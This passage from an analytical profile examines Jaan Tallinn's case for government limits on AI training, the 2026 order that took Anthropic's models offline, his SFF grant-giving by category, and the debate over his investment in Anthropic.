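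He knew less about China. He said its government's statements sounded reasonable and adult, but he couldn't tell what was behind them, and he called it a bit of a wild card. He did not count Chinese AI companies as a separate player. Hsu, who had just visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, thought Beijing would find it easier than Washington to restrain its companies once its leaders believed in the danger, and Tallinn agreed. The rest of the world has most of the people and economic resources, but he thought it was "asleep at the wheel". He said this would change quickly if other countries became as alert to AI as Denmark had been to American threats to annex Greenland.

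Tallinn thinks governments can stop a technology mainly because they have done it before. Companies could probably have made money from human cloning, but it didn't happen, and countries worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is less encouraging than he suggests. When Hsu objected in 2024 that nothing had slowed the arms race until the countries decided it was in their interest to slow down, Tallinn said he had no easy answers.

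His own earlier views are an even more awkward objection. In 2019 he saw little hope of getting governments ready if advanced AI was years rather than decades away, and by April 2026 he thought it probably was. He had also told Palladium that he hoped casual observers would keep underestimating AI, so that people could agree on a plan before states began to fight over it. He now wants the public and politicians to take AI much more seriously.

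He doesn't seem to have addressed the contradiction directly. He came closest on Manifold in 2024, when he said ChatGPT had made it much easier to find politicians who understood the problem. He expected each new release to use up some of the time humanity had left, but also to strengthen people's resolve to act. This is a plausible reason to revise the 2019 judgement, since he could not have known then that hundreds of millions of people would soon be talking to an AI. It doesn't make success likely, and he doesn't claim it does. In 2023 he compared humanity to a cancer patient with a bad prognosis who might still recover. Someone with that view can reasonably press governments to act even if they will probably be too slow, as long as nothing else is more likely to work.

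Events in 2026 showed that a government could at least act quickly. When Tallinn praised the Trump administration in December for stopping an Anthropic release, he very probably meant Fable 5, although Dina does not name the model. He can't have meant the original Mythos delay, which was Anthropic's own decision. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both models offline for everyone the same day. Fable 5 had already come out that Tuesday, so the order undid a public release more than it prevented one.

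According to a senior official cited in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), the reason for the order was the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5. The order had little to do with extinction. Anthropic objected that the order gave no specific security reason, but the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The restrictions had ended by 1 July, less than three weeks later.

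The episode therefore weakens Tallinn's old doubt that governments can act in time, but supports his description of Washington as conflicted. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed another that made government vetting of new models voluntary. In July, according to ChinaTechNews, the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official said it did not approve private releases.

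### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think the largest AI companies want regulation to protect their lead, and others see alarming predictions as advertising for powerful products. Tallinn partly accepts this suspicion about their motives. He said in April 2026 that company leaders may admit the danger because they believe in it, but that they also gain from doing so, because many of the best researchers think AI could get out of hand and don't want to work for someone who dismisses the idea. He mentioned as possible evidence the billions that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay to attract staff to Meta, whose best-known AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long dismissed the danger.

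Anthropic's experience is the best answer to critics who call such warnings advertising. The company warned that Mythos could help hackers attack critical computer networks, and officials became increasingly concerned. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Amodei had come to Washington and basically announced that he had created a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Within months, the government had forced the company's newest models off the market. OpenAI did not welcome government control as protection from smaller rivals either. When the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, it complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

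This doesn't clear the companies entirely. A large developer might want mild rules that it can help to write and still object to a sudden ban, and a model that frightens the government may well impress customers. The charge fits Tallinn less well, because he was already worried about AI in 2009, before DeepMind or Anthropic existed for him to invest in. A selfish motive also wouldn't make his premises false. Others can check most of them, such as those about how companies behave under competition and how much of their research AI now does. But his estimate of the risk from training rests largely on his own judgement, so readers have more reason to ask what he stands to gain.

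## Where his money has gone since 2023

Tallinn gives away more than he did before 2023, and a large share now goes to AI governance. He also remains an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose AI training he wants governments to stop.

### How much he gives

Tallinn's pledge set a minimum for his grants each year, based on that year's lowest price of ether. In 2021 he made $22 million of grants, more than the minimum. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) gives the lowest price for 2024 as $2,100, which set the minimum at 20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million. His donations in 2024 paid for $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and philanthropic software.

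SFF's yearly totals cover the years in between, although they include other donors' money. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of SFF's home page, lists these amounts:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF total ($ million) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 35 |

Tallinn's average giving rose from $18 million a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $36 million a year in the next three years. This is weak evidence that he became more alarmed. The lowest price of ether nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, so his pledge required him to give almost three times as much even if his views stayed the same. His actual giving grew somewhat less, by a factor of 2.3.

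The pledge ran through 2024, but Tallinn said his philanthropy would continue. He gave more than $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. According to the grants directory Granted AI, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and announce the recipients in the autumn.

When someone asked Tallinn online whether he had a plan for giving away his money before advanced AI arrived, he said he had none. He explained that his forecasts were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious to him what to spend it on.

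### How far he chooses the recipients

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses recommenders' estimates to decide its grants, and its funders choose how far to trust each recommender's estimates. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, he could also adjust the final amounts himself, so he made the final decision on every grant.

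Twelve recommenders took part: six on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. They included Nathan Labenz, who had interviewed Tallinn in 2023, and Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. MIRI received $1.6 million in the round, but only $46,000 came through the main track, where Bourgon and Soares sat. The rest came from the freedom track, whose named members were the AI ethicist Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

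SFF had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in total, but recommended $34.3 million. It had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to allocate $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom track allocated $14 million and the fairness track only $1.8 million. Because money goes first to the recommenders the funder values most, Tallinn probably rated the freedom track's members highly. The round is better evidence of whose judgement he trusts than of his opinion of any one recipient.

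About $9.7 million of the money, including $1.4 million of MIRI's grant, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Tallinn called matching an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because competition for funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had become so intense. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them.

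### What the 2025 grants paid for

SFF describes nearly every grant in the 2025 round as general support, so the table below sorts them by what each recipient mainly does. Technical research covers recipients that mainly study AI systems, test them or try to make them safe, and those that train people to do this work. Governance and advocacy covers work on laws, policy and standards, and campaigns to influence them. The last group includes recipients that do both kinds of work, along with forecasters, journalists, shared infrastructure and some small projects that fit neither description.

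| Group | Total | Share of AI grants | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $6.0 million | 20% | PIBBSS ($1.0 million), FAR AI ($0.9 million), ACS Research ($0.7 million) |
| Governance and advocacy | $14.5 million | 47% | AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million), MIRI ($1.6 million), RAND's technology and security centre ($1.0 million) |
| Mixed or other | $10.1 million | 33% | AI Futures Project ($2.0 million), Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.3 million), Palisade Research ($1.1 million) |

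The remaining $3.8 million or so went to other causes. The largest of these grants was $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from using it to make dangerous viruses. By this count, AI received 89 per cent of the money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an independent analysis of the round, puts AI at 86 per cent and biosecurity at 7 per cent.

Several of these classifications are debatable. The AI Futures Project mainly makes forecasts, including the *AI 2027* scenario. Tallinn told Manifold that he had supported the scenario and still relied on it for his own expectations. Palisade Research tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and shows the results to officials and the public. The Tarbell Center, which received $0.8 million, supports journalists who cover AI. If all three counted as advocacy, governance would have 60 per cent of the AI money.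 If MIRI counted as technical research, as it would have a decade ago, governance would still have 42 per cent and technical research 25 per cent.

Popular Science reported totals in 2018 that allow a rough comparison with his earlier giving. By then, Tallinn had given about $1.1 million to three institutions, none of which worked mainly on AI policy. More than half went to MIRI, which was then doing mathematical research on how to align AI. The rest went to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which studied many kinds of risk and belong in the mixed group.

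| | Three grantees named in 2018 | SFF round of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 54% | 20% |
| Governance and advocacy | 0% | 47% |
| Mixed or other | about 46% | 33% |

The first column covers only three of the 10 to 20 organisations and projects he had supported, so its percentages are much less reliable than those in the second. Because of the seven-year gap, these figures also can't show whether the change came before or after ChatGPT. But the direction of the change fits what he has said since 2023, and it could have happened partly because organisations he already funded changed their work. He funded MIRI throughout, for example, as it moved from mathematics to campaigning for an international treaty.

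Tallinn still funds technical research. The 2025 round gave it more than five times as much as the three early grantees had received together over many years. Only some of the governance money supports a halt to training. MIRI campaigns for one, but RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which received $0.8 million, mostly produce policy research that a government could use for much milder rules. A donor with no strong view on a moratorium might have chosen many of the same recipients, because there were far more credible policy organisations to fund in 2025 than in 2018.

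Tallinn says that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's list. If he gave as much outside the 2025 round as through it, and all of that outside money went to technical research, technical work would have received about $40 million and governance $14.5 million. Such a lopsided split is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published grants.

### His stake in Anthropic

By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. He declared Plan A a failure that month but kept investing. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that Sequent will work first on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. That business doesn't obviously compete with the AI companies he wants to restrain. His Anthropic shares are harder to reconcile with his call for government limits on AI.

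Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that the sale created enormous fortunes for founders, early employees and investors. Ten days later, Forbes.kz retold a Forbes article about Tallinn in Russian, under the title *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"). The title suggests his stake is worth at least several hundred million dollars, though Semafor had already called him a billionaire in 2023.

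The only specific figure for the stake's value, about $10 billion, is an estimate Hsu got from an AI system before interviewing Tallinn in April 2026. Hsu warned that it could be totally wrong, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor denied it.

According to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), the investment firm Sound Ventures reportedly owned 0.5 per cent of Anthropic, worth about $8.75 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share. That values the company at about $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a $10 billion stake would be a little under 0.6 per cent of the company, and a $1 billion stake a little under 0.06 per cent. Either is plausible for Tallinn, who led the first funding round before later investors diluted his share.

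Tallinn doesn't appear to have said whether he has sold any shares. In early December 2026 Dina still described him as an early investor in the company.

Anthropic received Tallinn's money when he bought newly issued shares, and it gets no more from him by his holding them. If he sold them now, the buyer would pay him rather than the company, so a sale would do almost nothing to slow Anthropic down. The stake matters because it could bias what he says and could fund much more philanthropy. Any bias would work against his calls for a moratorium, which would probably reduce the value of his shares.

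The stake also gives him little influence. He told Manifold that each shareholder had less of a voice as Anthropic's board grew, and that the company moved so fast that it was hard to follow from outside San Francisco. He said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. He had turned down a board seat because he expected it to create a conflict of interest and interfere with his work at FLI.

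### The dispute over investing in AI companies

In 2025 a critic wrote online about the investors who had helped start Anthropic, and Tallinn joined the discussion to defend himself. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz and FLI had followed similar policies.

Tallinn repeated that if he had refused to invest in Anthropic, venture capital firms would probably have funded it from the start. He added that he gives away more as his wealth rises, and that his giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly. Shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI advances quickly, so he would have more to give when it is needed more.

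Tallinn accepted that the criticism was fair when applied to a policy for everyone in his position rather than to a single purchase. Suppose ten investors who fear AI are each offered shares in a new company, and each knows that another investor would take their place. Each can correctly conclude that refusing alone changes nothing, so all ten invest. If all ten had refused, the company might have struggled, but only if ordinary venture capital had not filled the gap, and Tallinn thinks it would have.

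Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn took this as an example of the policy view, which he associated with functional decision theory. Under that theory, people should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do. Dai rejected Tallinn's interpretation. He suspected that people's values, beliefs and tolerance for risk differ too much for one person's choice to determine many others', so the group he was deciding for might include little more than copies of himself.

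Dai's actual reasons were that he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or to take part personally in something he thought increased existential risk. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias his thinking and speech in Anthropic's favour. Tallinn can't easily answer these reasons with his argument about venture capital, because they hold even if Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him or Dai.

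Tallinn conceded much of the point about approval. He said it had made him hesitate at the time, and that he had called Yudkowsky and Soares to discuss it. But a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him, though he allowed that the difference might still become clear.

The critic also argued that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise it later. Tallinn's record since 2023 is mixed. He complained publicly that Anthropic hadn't signed the pause letter, and in December 2026 he welcomed a government order against one of its models. But in 2023, when he was a board observer at Anthropic, he wouldn't say whether a leaked account of its fundraising plans was accurate. Someone with no ties to the company could have discussed the leak more freely, but probably wouldn't have known whether it was accurate.

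The critic thought Anthropic would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and could have lost much of its support if people worried about AI had jointly refused to help it. Tallinn was certain that the founders could have set up the company and raised as much money anyway, perhaps at a better price. He was not sure about recruiting, but found it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped early on.

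This concession is his most damaging. A venture capital firm could have replaced his money, but not his reputation as someone who took the danger seriously. That reputation had led Price to take AI risk seriously before the two founded CSER. A researcher deciding whether Anthropic was a responsible place to work might well have given it similar weight.

Tallinn also believed the founders had not wanted venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. If so, he offered them something they valued and could not easily get elsewhere. They could still have raised the money without him, but perhaps on terms they liked less.

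The critic asked whether the safety work that Tallinn's money had supported made up for the extra competition it encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question. He said uncertainty over whether a grant does good or harm also comes up repeatedly in SFF's debates.

Asked whether he had managed to take any profits out of Anthropic, Tallinn replied that the difficulty of turning his shares into cash was a big constraint on his philanthropy. He also conceded that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds did not work too well if advanced AI was very close. By December 2026 he was warning of extinction within a few years, a timeline on which, by his own account, the policy would not work well.

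The public sale makes this less of a problem. Early shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling, but they should then find plenty of buyers, especially as Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December. A $1 billion stake would fund nearly 20 years of giving at the 2024 rate, and a $10 billion stake nearly 200. If Tallinn expects only a few years to remain, his policy gives him a strong reason to sell soon and give much faster than he has so far.

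He may not be the only large donor by then. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $150 billion at the first day's opening price. Some of that will probably go to AI safety, which makes Tallinn's money less important for technical research. The founders are much less likely to pay for a campaign to stop their own company from training models, so his money could make more difference there.
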